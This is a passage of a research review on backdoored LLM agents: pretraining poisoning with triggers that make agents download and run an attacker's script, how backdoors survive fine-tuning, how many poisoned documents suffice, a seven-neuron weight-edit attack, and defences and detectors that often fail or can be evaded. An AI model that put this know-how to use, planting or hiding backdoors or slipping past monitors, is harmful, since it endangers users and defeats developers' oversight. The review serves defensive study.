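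| Learning rate compared with coding | not reported | one-fiftieth | one-fifth to two-fifths | same |
| Poisoned share of the planting data | unclear, 50% or 100% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Trigger | two-word phrase or fake product | legal notice of about 35 words | long hidden essay | short code comment |
| Clean data compared with test tasks | same kind, partly familiar to the models | mostly a different kind | same websites, mostly familiar | same kind, new tasks |
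| How the researchers score ASR | once per task | over a whole run | over a whole run | on a single continuation |

The most obvious possible explanation is the amount of retraining. By the odds calculation above, the light retraining of the command-line, shopping and customer-service agents could have removed much of a backdoor's strength without reducing its ASR.

This explanation works less well for the web agent. Its learning rate was only 2.5 to 5 times lower than the coding agents', and each update used 128 examples rather than 8. If the developer trained on the whole cleaned dataset, the web model processed about 90,000 examples, although each was a single page and action rather than a full trajectory. That is substantial retraining, but the ASR stayed at 100%. The model's familiarity with those pages is still a plausible reason the backdoor survived.

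Trigger length may matter too. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues on chat models whose backdoors disabled their safety training. Backdoors with long triggers still worked after several rounds of renewed safety training, while those with short triggers were nearly useless after one. Cao and colleagues found that after a short trigger, the model's internal activity still mostly reflected the harmful request, so training the model to refuse such requests also overwrote the backdoor. Similarly, a long essay on a web page might make triggered input more distinct from clean input than a short comment in a code file does. But the backdoor triggered by the two-word phrase "you know" survived in the command-line agents, so backdoors with short triggers don't always fade.

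*Malice in Agentland* tests how trigger length affects the planting of a backdoor. With 5% poisoned data, a trigger essay of about 100 tokens produced an ASR of 98.2%, and one of about 500 tokens produced 90.9%. A 100-token string of random-looking codes reached only 8.4%. The web agent learned meaningful text as a trigger much more easily, while length made little difference. Boisvert and colleagues did not retrain these variants on clean data, so we don't know which would have survived best.

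The share of poisoned data is a less likely explanation, because it was high in every experiment. The backdoors could still have differed in strength, but only Zhan and colleagues measured it. Their ordinary backdoor succeeded in all 100 test cases before retraining, so it was not visibly weaker than the backdoors that survived elsewhere. Strength alone also doesn't explain why the smaller customer-service agent's backdoor did not fade quickly, since it worked only about half the time before clean fine-tuning.

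Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. In the customer-service and web tests, the agent could take the malicious action at any point after reading the trigger, while the coding agents had only one chance, so comparing 7% with 100% directly exaggerates the difference.

No experiment isolates any of these factors. A useful one would retrain the customer-service agent on several thousand new airline trajectories, varying the learning rate while keeping the trigger and the backdoored model fixed. Measuring the backdoor's strength throughout retraining would show whether it weakens before its ASR starts to fall. Scoring the same agents on single continuations and over whole runs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test.

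## Can a backdoor planted in pretraining survive the making of an agent?

A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive the making of an agent, at least in small models. Hu and colleagues added poisoned documents to the web text used to pretrain several models, then trained the models to be command-line agents using only clean data. When a request mentioned a certain kind of file path, the largest agent produced the attacker's command in about half of single attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, it did so in fewer than 2%.

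In the experiments so far, the attacker trained the model or tampered with the examples that taught it to act as an agent. Here the attacker only publishes text and hopes it ends up in the pretraining corpus, without knowing the model's architecture, the rest of its data or how the agent's requests will be formatted. Because the backdoor is planted in pretraining, it has to survive everything that turns a raw language model into an agent, not just a later round of adaptation.

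### Earlier attacks on chatbots

The closest precedent is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), who pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of the text, and then trained the models into chatbots on clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the chatbot produce gibberish, another made it repeat its private instructions, and an attack without a trigger made it favour particular products or false facts. The fourth attack, meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

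Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They didn't test whether this backdoor survived the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. They did test a different backdoor, which switched the model's language, and its ASR slowly fell as they continued pretraining on clean text. Versions that all started near 100% lost ASR at different rates, so here too a near-perfect initial ASR was a poor guide to persistence.

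Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy because any nonsense will do, but a backdoored agent has to produce one exact, working command in a format that never appeared in the poisoned text.

### From web text to a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, using the architectures of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned 0.1% came to roughly half a million short documents. They trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of size, trigger and type of poison.

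Clean fine-tuning then used about 144,000 examples. Nearly half were terminal and coding tasks, and the rest covered general conversation, reasoning and safety. Five passes took about 11,200 updates of 64 examples each. Counting repeats, the model processed about 30 times as many examples as Zhan and colleagues' coding agents did, but many of these examples were a single request and command, while theirs were long trajectories.

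The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model two answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. It used about 9,400 safety-related pairs. The last stage was GRPO on 200 command-line tasks, which rewarded correct results. Each task took a single command, so the researchers didn't test how the backdoor behaves when an agent reads a result and chooses its next action.

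The finished 4B agents were weak but showed no sign of damage from the poison. Their commands matched the reference exactly in 11.5% of ordinary test cases, compared with 11.9% for an agent trained without poison.

### Two kinds of poison and two triggers

The malicious action is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the backdoor's effect can change long after training.

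Some models learned from poisoned conversations, in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. The researchers formatted these in 32 public chat styles but left out the one the developer would use. Other models learned from prose that states the link between the trigger and the command as fact. In one example, a programmer's note about a routine fix mentions that a step at a certain file path now runs the command to install a component. Such documents have no chat formatting for a filter to catch.

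The rare-string trigger is a row of ten half-width East Asian full stops, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The path trigger is any file path containing "anthropic", the name of the AI company where several of the researchers work. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant a trigger once the agent was in use.

### Why the attack appears only after clean fine-tuning

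The table gives the ASR, in percent, for the 4B models that learned from prose, averaged over three training runs. The main measure counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the attacker's command.

| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, any of 32 attempts | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| File path, single attempt | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
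| Rare string, any of 32 attempts | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues explain the rise during fine-tuning as clean data activating a backdoor that was already there. A freshly pretrained model can't yet use the developer's chat format. Its pretraining data may have paired a certain path with a certain command many times, but the model has not learned to answer a request by writing a command. Fine-tuning teaches it to do so, and the commands it writes then reflect that pairing.

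This is plausible, though the 30.2% averages very different runs. One model produced the command for 85.0% of requests before any fine-tuning, while the other two did so for less than 5%. At least one model could therefore use the link without having learned the format.

The low starting point also makes persistence hard to measure. In the earlier experiments, the fall in ASR showed how much retraining had removed. Here, ASR could have risen even if fine-tuning weakened the link considerably, because fine-tuning may also have given the model its first real chance to act on that link. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the command in ordinary prose about such a path, before and after fine-tuning, would help separate these two effects.

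After fine-tuning, the ASR for the path trigger hardly changed. DPO used safety conversations, so it was unlikely to affect the ASR. GRPO made the agents considerably better at writing commands, and its learning rate was half that of fine-tuning, compared with a hundredth for the coding agents. The backdoor's survival is therefore harder to explain by reinforcement learning having barely changed the model. The ASR for the rare string fell from 13.8% to 10.5%, but this drop is small compared with the differences between training runs, whose final ASRs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

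### One attempt or thirty-two

Hu and colleagues count any success in 32 attempts because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is a reasonable measure of the eventual danger, but it can't be compared directly with the ASRs in earlier sections. The nearest equivalent to the coding agents' scores is the single-attempt figure of 50.9%, which ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, includes the same caution about the 92.7% figure. It adds that the researchers only checked the text of the agent's output, so the figure doesn't measure how often the script ran. A second model classified 98.5% of a sample of the path-triggered commands as ones that would work if run.

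The two measures also show that some requests set off the backdoor much more easily than others. If every request containing the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes came from a small group of requests, for which the command appeared in about 17% of attempts. An attacker would gain more from reaching many different tasks than from making many attempts at one.

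### Whether the path is really the trigger

Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command, as expected, because it contains an address they had never seen. The poisoned agents never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line requests either. For the rare string, the researchers also ran the same tasks with the string removed or replaced by a harmless identifier. The command then appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts, which is good evidence that the string sets off the backdoor.

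The evidence for the path trigger is weaker. The test requests ask for help setting something up, and one asks the agent to prepare a group of servers using "the remote setup script". Downloading and running a script is a natural response to that, so a model that had only learned the attacker's command as a common way to install things might produce it whatever the path was. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install anything because those might act as triggers themselves. But they don't report testing the setup requests with a different company's name in the path.

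They show that new paths work as well as those in the poisoned documents, with ASRs of 92.0% and 92.2% after fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that the model learned the general pattern of an "anthropic" path, but the same result would appear if the path hardly mattered. Changing only the company name in each request would settle whether the path matters. It would also properly measure the false trigger rate on the inputs most likely to cause false triggers.

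The missing test also makes the two triggers harder to compare. The path appears in requests where the malicious command fits the task, while the rare string appears in unrelated tasks, such as checking when files last changed. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers.

### Stated facts and demonstrated behaviour

For the path trigger in the 4B models, prose produced a final ASR of 92.7% and conversations only 3.2%, counting any success in 32 attempts. For the rare-string trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. This is surprising, because the conversations look much more like what the agent does later than the prose does.

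Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a habit of response from conversations but something more like a belief from prose. Clean fine-tuning could overwrite the habit, since it contains thousands of conversations with good responses, but it would leave the belief uncorrected because it contains nothing about what happens at these paths. The agent would then run the command because it had learned that this is how installation works there.

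Other research makes it plausible that a model can act on something it has only read. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text about a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Taken out of context* (2023) suggests that varied wording in the training text matters for this ability. A GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters performed the described tasks with 17% accuracy when its training text worded the descriptions in many different ways, compared with about 2% for an untrained model. Without the varied wording, it did no better than the untrained model.

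In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests for how deeply a model holds an implanted fact. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents for each false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model generally used such claims in practical tasks with tools, and kept to them when a second model argued against them. It held claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. That might be one reason the rare string worked so poorly, since a row of full stops is a less plausible reason to install software than a company path with its own setup script.

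These results don't show that the poisoned agents hold a belief. The model may have learned only that a certain path and a certain command tend to appear together. The two kinds of poison also differed in variety, as well as in whether they stated or demonstrated the link. The prose came in 50 styles, such as manuals and forum answers, and the conversations in 20, which could account for part of the gap. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they planted only a fixed string, and that more flexible behaviour might not last as well.

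Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Indirect questions.** Someone could ask the agent which outside servers a firewall must allow for an installation at an "anthropic" path. A model with a belief should name the attacker's server, while one with only a habit of response should not.
- **Correction in prose.** Researchers could fine-tune the model on documents that describe a different installation method for those paths. If the backdoor rests on a belief, this should weaken it more than the same amount of ordinary agent training.
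- **Separating content from format.** Terminal logs could show the command running at such a path without stating any rule, and chat transcripts could state the rule without anyone following it. Keeping the number of styles equal would show which difference matters.
- **Testing the old chat formats.** The habit explanation assumes that the models learned from the poisoned conversations and later lost what they had learned. Testing the models in the 32 poisoned formats, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether they had ever learned the response.

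### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

The next table shows the percent ASR for prose poison after GRPO, counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. The brackets give the lowest and highest values from the three training runs.

| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) |
| Rare string | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) |

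In single attempts, the path trigger worked 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of the time. The averages rise with each increase in model size, and the path trigger worked more often in every 4B run than in any 1.7B run. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, and they expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. However, the larger models may instead have learned the association better in the first place.

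*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted bias after clean fine-tuning. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were pretrained on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the resulting bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. Comments without chat labels left almost no bias in the two largest models, even though they were more like ordinary prose.

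The two results don't directly contradict each other. A general preference has no trigger to separate it from ordinary conversation, so clean fine-tuning can probably change it more easily. The comments without labels were still question-and-answer pairs, drawn from only 40 examples, rather than varied documents stating a fact. The amount of clean text also differed, since Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more, while Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens. Hu's small models were therefore trained on far more text for their size.

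One of the smaller experiments by Hu and colleagues suggests this may matter. They put 50,000 poisoned documents into a 40-billion-token corpus for a 1.7B model, and the rare string had a final ASR of 20.8%. The same number of documents in a 100-billion-token corpus for a 4B model produced an ASR of 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck may explain much of the difference, but size clearly didn't decide the outcome here.

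### How much poison an attacker would need

The lowest share of poison that still had an effect was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens. With the rare string as the trigger, the 4B agent produced the command in 0.07% of single attempts (about 22 of 32,000) and at least once for 1.4% of requests. The backdoor was probably real, because the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, but it would be of little use to an attacker who could reach only a few users.

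Agents whose pretraining data included 250 poisoned documents never produced the command, although that number was enough to cause gibberish in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The tests covered all three sizes with the path trigger and the two smaller sizes with the rare string. A malicious command seems to need far more poisoned documents than gibberish does, at least if it has to survive the training that turns a model into an agent.

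Getting that much text into a corpus could be difficult. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment posted on a randomly chosen web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, because most pages don't take comments and filters discard most of those that are posted. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 1.9 million pages to plant 2,500 poisoned documents, and on nearly 400 million to plant the half million used in the main experiment. Attackers could also use other methods, such as publishing their own sites. Zhang and colleagues calculate from earlier work that well-timed edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of one pretraining dataset. A fixed share is harder to reach in a larger corpus, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as it did for gibberish, the attack would remain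 feasible as corpora grow, but nobody has shown that this holds for malicious commands.

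## Can a defender remove or find a backdoor without knowing its trigger?

A defender can often disable an unknown backdoor in an agent, but can't easily confirm that it is gone. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor in a suspect agent and then removes it with further training. The attacker's backdoor usually stopped working too. They did not compare this method with ordinary clean fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the second backdoor contributed. Methods for detecting backdoors inside a model have found some, but they produce many false alarms or work only on certain kinds of backdoor.

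A defender who knew the trigger could fine-tune the agent on examples that pair the trigger with proper behavior. Without knowing the trigger, the defender has to train on other examples and hope that this disturbs the backdoor. Planting and then removing a second backdoor might help if the model uses some of the same internal components for both, because removing the new one could also damage the old one.

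### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, in AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers for their backdoors are the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request, and a formal writing style. The malicious actions include transferring money, changing a password, emailing an outsider and deleting files. Each backdoored agent writes a set phrase before acting, such as "Language trigger detected!", so the researchers can measure how often it detects the trigger separately from how often it takes the malicious action.

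The procedure has three stages:

1. The attacker trains a backdoor into the model. For example, a request in French makes the agent delete the directory that holds the user's access keys.
2. The defender, who knows neither the trigger nor the action, trains a different backdoor into the same model. For example, the agent creates a calendar event whenever the user is in Reykjavik. Half of the training examples show this, and the other half are ordinary trajectories.
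3. The defender fine-tunes the model again, on examples in which the user is in Reykjavik and the agent behaves normally.

A defensive backdoor should be harmless, like the calendar event, but most of those in the experiments were not, because the researchers drew the attacker's and defender's backdoors from the same list of actions. They left out pairs that shared a trigger or an action, since a real defender wouldn't know the attacker's trigger or action.

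### What happened to the attacker's backdoor

The table shows results after the second stage, before the defender removes the defensive backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is for the attacker's original action.

| Outcome | Definition | In the example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | ASR below 5%, and the agent rarely writes the phrase | The agent treats French requests like any others | 56 |
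| Rerouted | ASR of 5% or less, but the agent still writes the phrase at least half the time | The agent announces the language trigger and deletes nothing, but may create a calendar event | 19 |
| Partly surviving | ASR between 5% and 50% | The agent deletes the keys after one French request in four | 10 |
| Persistent | ASR of 50% or more | The agent deletes the keys after most French requests | 15 |

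Huang and colleagues describe this as erasing about 56% of backdoors across 115 experiments, but the four counts add up to 100. The percentages leave out the other 15 experiments, in which the defensive backdoor failed to take hold. Excluding them is reasonable, because defenders can test their own backdoor and would notice the failure. The share erased across all 115 experiments is 49%.

The name "rerouted" is a little misleading, because the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 pairs. In at least five of the others it apparently never did, so those agents announced the trigger and then took neither action. Some agents in the erased group no longer wrote the phrase, but the attacker's trigger still made them take the defender's action.

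The attacker's action had almost disappeared in 75 of the 100 pairs, so the result is better than 56% for someone who cares only about that action. The action still worked in the other 25, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which group an agent belongs to.

### The missing comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

None of the defender's second-stage training examples contained the attacker's trigger or action, so for the attacker's backdoor, this stage was clean fine-tuning with some unusual examples mixed in. Clean fine-tuning alone removed most of the attack success in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, so the defensive backdoor may have added little or nothing to the defense.

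Huang and colleagues trained agents on only ordinary trajectories, but they started from the original model, which had no backdoor, and measured only how well the agents did their normal work. The agent for everyday tasks completed none of its 26 tasks because it never marked the end of its reasoning, so the scaffold never found its tool calls. A proper comparison would have to avoid this failure, since broken tool calls also reduce the ASR to zero.

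The simplest fix would be to repeat the second stage with the same number of updates, replacing the examples of the defensive backdoor with more ordinary trajectories. If about 56% of the attackers' backdoors still disappeared, defenders could skip the defensive backdoor.

### Why similar triggers may have helped

When the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages or two locations, the attacker's backdoor was always either erased or rerouted. Neither the type of task nor the choice between full training and an adapter predicted the outcome. If this pattern holds more widely, a defender could plant several defensive backdoors in turn, one for each kind of trigger an attacker might plausibly use.

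However, triggers of the same kind also shared a phrase. For example, an agent with any language backdoor writes "Language trigger detected!" and then names the task it is about to do. When the defender trains in another language backdoor, the model learns to take a new action after the same phrase, which could directly overwrite the attacker's action. The rerouted pairs fit this explanation, since the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action 58% of the time on average when the triggers were of the same kind and 23% when they were not.

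A real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce the trigger, and even less reason to make it use the defender's words. Repeating the experiment with a different phrase for each backdoor, or with no phrase, would show whether the similarity of the triggers matters.

A smaller experiment suggests that a backdoor's survival also depends on which model generated the poisoned trajectories. Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors that had survived best on everyday tasks, with ASRs of 54% to 77%, and planted them again using trajectories from Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi K2.5. Both versions had an ASR of 100% at release, but the defender's training erased four of the five new ones.

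But the researchers chose these five because they survived unusually well, and some of that was probably luck. Planted again with fresh training runs, they might have survived less well even with the same source of trajectories. The researchers would need to repeat the Kimi version as well to separate the two explanations.

### Removing the defensive backdoor

In the third stage, Huang and colleagues tried two ways of removing the defensive backdoor by training the agent. In one, the training examples show the agent ignoring the trigger and doing the user's task. In the other, they show the agent announcing the trigger, declining to take the associated action and then doing the task. The defensive backdoor stopped working completely in 37 of the 40 runs they report, and its ASR was still 1% or 2% in the other three.

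The attack success rate of the attacker's backdoor also ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first kind of example and 14 of 18 with the second. This difference could be due to chance. Ignoring the trigger lowered the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points, a modest drop.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the third stage erases almost all the backdoors that survived the second. The 35 successes in 40 runs are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The runs disproportionately involved agents whose original backdoor was no longer persistent, so some of the 35 backdoors had probably stopped working before the third stage began. The third stage also included another round of fine-tuning, which Huang and colleagues again did not compare with the same amount of ordinary training.

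### Whether the agent still recognises the trigger

An agent may still recognise a trigger after it stops taking the malicious action. The rerouted pairs are the best evidence for this, since those agents still wrote the phrase for the attacker's trigger but almost never took the attacker's action. Huang and colleagues also point to three agents they trained to announce the defensive trigger and refuse. All three still announced it every time, but this is weaker evidence because they were trained to do so.

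The researchers also examined one agent with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words the model's internal activity at each layer makes more likely in the output. The attacker's backdoor made this agent transfer money when the user connected from certain network addresses. After the defender planted and removed another backdoor, the agent behaved normally when users connected from those addresses, but words related to the attacker's trigger were still among the lens's top ten at some intermediate layers.

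This does not show that the agent still recognised the address. Before the clean-up, trigger-related words were prominent even when the user connected from a harmless address, and they faded only at the final layer. The researchers would have to show that the words are more prominent for the trigger than for a harmless address in the same cleaned agent, but they report results only for the trigger. They also calibrated the lens on the data used to plant and remove the backdoors rather than on general text, which may have made such words more likely to appear.

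Methods that seem to remove a backdoor may only hide it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If the same is true of backdoors, later training might bring one back, as happened in the chat models when researchers reversed the pirate training. Fine-tuning the cleaned agents on ordinary tasks and then testing the attacker's trigger again would check this directly.

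### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant several backdoors in the same model in case the defender removes some of them. Huang and colleagues trained agents with two, three or four backdoors and then added a defensive one. This erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%), compared with 56% when a model had only one. Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partly surviving, not fully persistent. When they then removed the defensive backdoor from agents that still had a survivor, 19 of the 21 original backdoors ended below 5%.

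They also tested a defender who somehow learns one of the attacker's triggers and trains directly against it. This always removed the known backdoor, and it brought 52 of 60 others (87%) below 5%. The results varied with the number of backdoors:

| Backdoors in the model | Training runs | Other backdoors brought below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Three | 9 | 18 of 18 |
| Four | 12 | 30 of 36 |

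An attacker needs only one backdoor to survive, so the share of runs that left any backdoor working matters more than the share of backdoors removed. The published counts imply that between 6 and 8 of the 27 runs left at least one other backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% or more. Training against the network-address trigger weakened the other backdoors least. In one case, a backdoor that transferred money after a French request kept an ASR of 100%. Finding and removing one backdoor therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

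### Watching a running agent for signs of a backdoor

If removal is unreliable, a defender might instead try to detect when a backdoor activates. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents a method for finding behaviours that fine-tuning added to a model, without access to the fine-tuning data. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and uses a standard decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the change. While the model runs, the defender measures how strongly its internal activity aligns with these directions. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, the trigger should produce unusual activity along them.

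Boisvert and colleagues tried this on their backdoored customer-service and web agents. The method flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so a flag gave the developer almost no evidence of an attack.

They blame the examples used to define normal activity. For the customer-service agent, these were mostly general function-calling conversations, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. The explanation is less convincing for the web agent, whose 10,000 examples came from the same simulated websites as the test, although other researchers had collected them and even small differences in format might matter. Calibrating on several hundred of the developer's own trajectories would test the method more fairly, and most developers would already have these.

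Models that screen what an agent reads and does also helped little. Boisvert and colleagues tested two on agents that had learned a backdoor from poisoned tools or web pages. The customer-service agent's ASR stayed at 100% with either model. The web agent's ASR fell from 92% to 85% with one and was 93% with the other.

### A backdoor in seven neurons

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, which makes a backdoor hard to pick out. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) showed that an attacker can also plant one by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, an attack they call Lazarus. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the attack's central idea on its own in February 2026.

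In the layers they edit, a neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to that state:

contribution = s(g · h) × (u · h) × d

Here h is the internal state, g and u are weights that control when the neuron responds, and d is the vector it adds, which makes some next tokens more likely. The function s(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^−z) works as a soft switch. At z = 10 it is almost 10, and at z = −10 it is about −0.0005.

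Some neurons contribute almost nothing on ordinary input, so changing them does little visible harm. Lazarus rewrites a few of these neurons in the last layer that contains them. Each rewritten neuron responds only after the trigger, and only at its own position in the malicious command, where it makes the command's next token more likely. A seven-token command needs about seven neurons.

The team tested the attack with a harmless command that prints a short message. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line agents, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. The model then produced the command in about 99% of triggered runs. Without the trigger, it did so in 3 of 2,169 runs for one backdoor and none of 2,104 for another. An edited version of the larger Qwen3.6-27B completed 37 of 88 ordinary command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference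 that could easily be due to chance.

The attacker needs to know how the agent formats its tool calls. A single edit fitted to 15 formats at once needed 60 neurons and produced a complete, correctly formatted command in only 40% of cases with a format outside those 15. Many of the failures in another format came from a misplaced bracket or separator rather than from the command itself.

### Would fine-tuning remove it?

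Zeng, Severi and colleagues do not report testing whether the edit survives later fine-tuning. The formula suggests that clean data would barely change the edited neurons directly. A training step changes a neuron's weights in proportion to how much they affect the output, and the switch is almost fully off on clean input. This is close to the extreme case described earlier, in which a backdoor has its own weights and clean training barely changes them.

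But the neurons still depend on earlier layers for their input. If fine-tuning changes how those layers represent the trigger, g · h might no longer become positive when the trigger appears, and the neurons would stay off. Full fine-tuning at a high learning rate seems more likely to cause this than a lightly trained adapter. Even a small disturbance might matter, because the neurons have to produce every token of the command in the right order.

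Pruning may suit this backdoor better than fine-tuning does. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, and the attacker used the same criterion to choose which neurons to edit. In two of the three models, the team could switch off 128 such neurons with very little effect on ordinary predictions, so a defender could remove quite a few. Nobody has yet shown that the edited neurons would be among them. Fine-pruning did little against the phone agents' backdoors, but those came from training and probably involved many neurons that the agents also needed for ordinary tasks.

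### Finding the edited neurons

The edit leaves unusual weights in the model, and the team tested two ways of finding them without a clean copy to compare against. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to inspect each suspect model for up to two hours. They also built a simple statistical detector from five measurements of the last layer's weights, such as whether one neuron's weights are far larger than its neighbours' and whether the vector that neuron adds points towards a single token.

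| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (73%) | 1 of 103 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56%) | 2 of 103 (2%) |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |

Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 143 models clean, but 47 of them had a backdoor. GPT-6 Astra either flagged a model or gave no verdict.

With so few test models, the detector's true detection rate could be from about 78% to 97%, and its false positive rate from 3% to 25%. The false positives would be a serious problem for a site that hosts models. If one model in a thousand had such an edit, a scan of 100,000 models would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag about 9,700. A company checking a single model before building on it could tolerate a 10% chance of a false alarm, since it could then inspect the model more closely.

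The edited test models were also very similar to the ones used to build the detector. All 114 are variants of three base models with two kinds of trigger each, and most differ only in the settings used to refine the edit. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to make the edit less conspicuous by spreading the command over more neurons. The team's analysis implies that individual neurons would then not need to stand out as much. The team also did not test the detector on backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the method used for most of the backdoors in the agent experiments.

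A developer who has the original model can compare it directly with the suspect one. An edit like this one changes a few neurons greatly, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. Shone and Dunlap also found that comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of its base model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors that came from training. The comparison only works if the seller is honest about the base model or the buyer can identify it.

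### Finding the trigger or switching the backdoor off

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks detection methods on several kinds of attack, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A developer could discard a flagged model, but would not know which trigger to train against.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still be able to guess an obvious malicious action, such as stealing passwords. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger by working backwards from the action. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the action, then looked at which concepts those changes resembled. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings. The method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed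 in more realistic settings.

A defender who can't find the trigger might still try to suppress the backdoor while the model runs. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity to try to push it away from the backdoored behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were mainly concerned with the thousands of public models that individuals have altered to stop them refusing requests. The weights of these models already differ from the originals, so a difference alone doesn't suggest a backdoor.

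A steering vector built from six general questions that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to detect sleeper agents worked no better than vectors chosen at random. No single vector switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A vector built from examples with the trigger worked better, but a defender who had those examples could simply train the model against them.

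After steering, some models still did well on multiple-choice questions but gave worse written answers, so common tests can also miss damage from steering. This damage could be worse for an agent than it looks on a benchmark, because an agent has to write exact commands over many steps.

Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, report much better results, finding their method effective against several backdoor attacks. The method compares how a model represents pairs of prompts and uses the differences to choose a steering direction. The better results could come from the method or from easier conditions. Running the method on the 16 models from *Ghost Hunt*, with no triggered examples and with both written and multiple-choice tests, would show which explanation is right.

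## What do these results add to the sleeper-agent threat model?

The agent experiments make one version of the sleeper-agent threat more serious, the one in which a malicious trainer hides a behaviour in a model that other people will use. A backdoored agent takes real actions, a stranger can trigger the backdoor, and a single success may do all the damage the attacker wants. The experiments provide very little evidence about the other version, in which a model hides goals of its own, because none of the agents tested had a goal to protect.

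### The original sleeper agents

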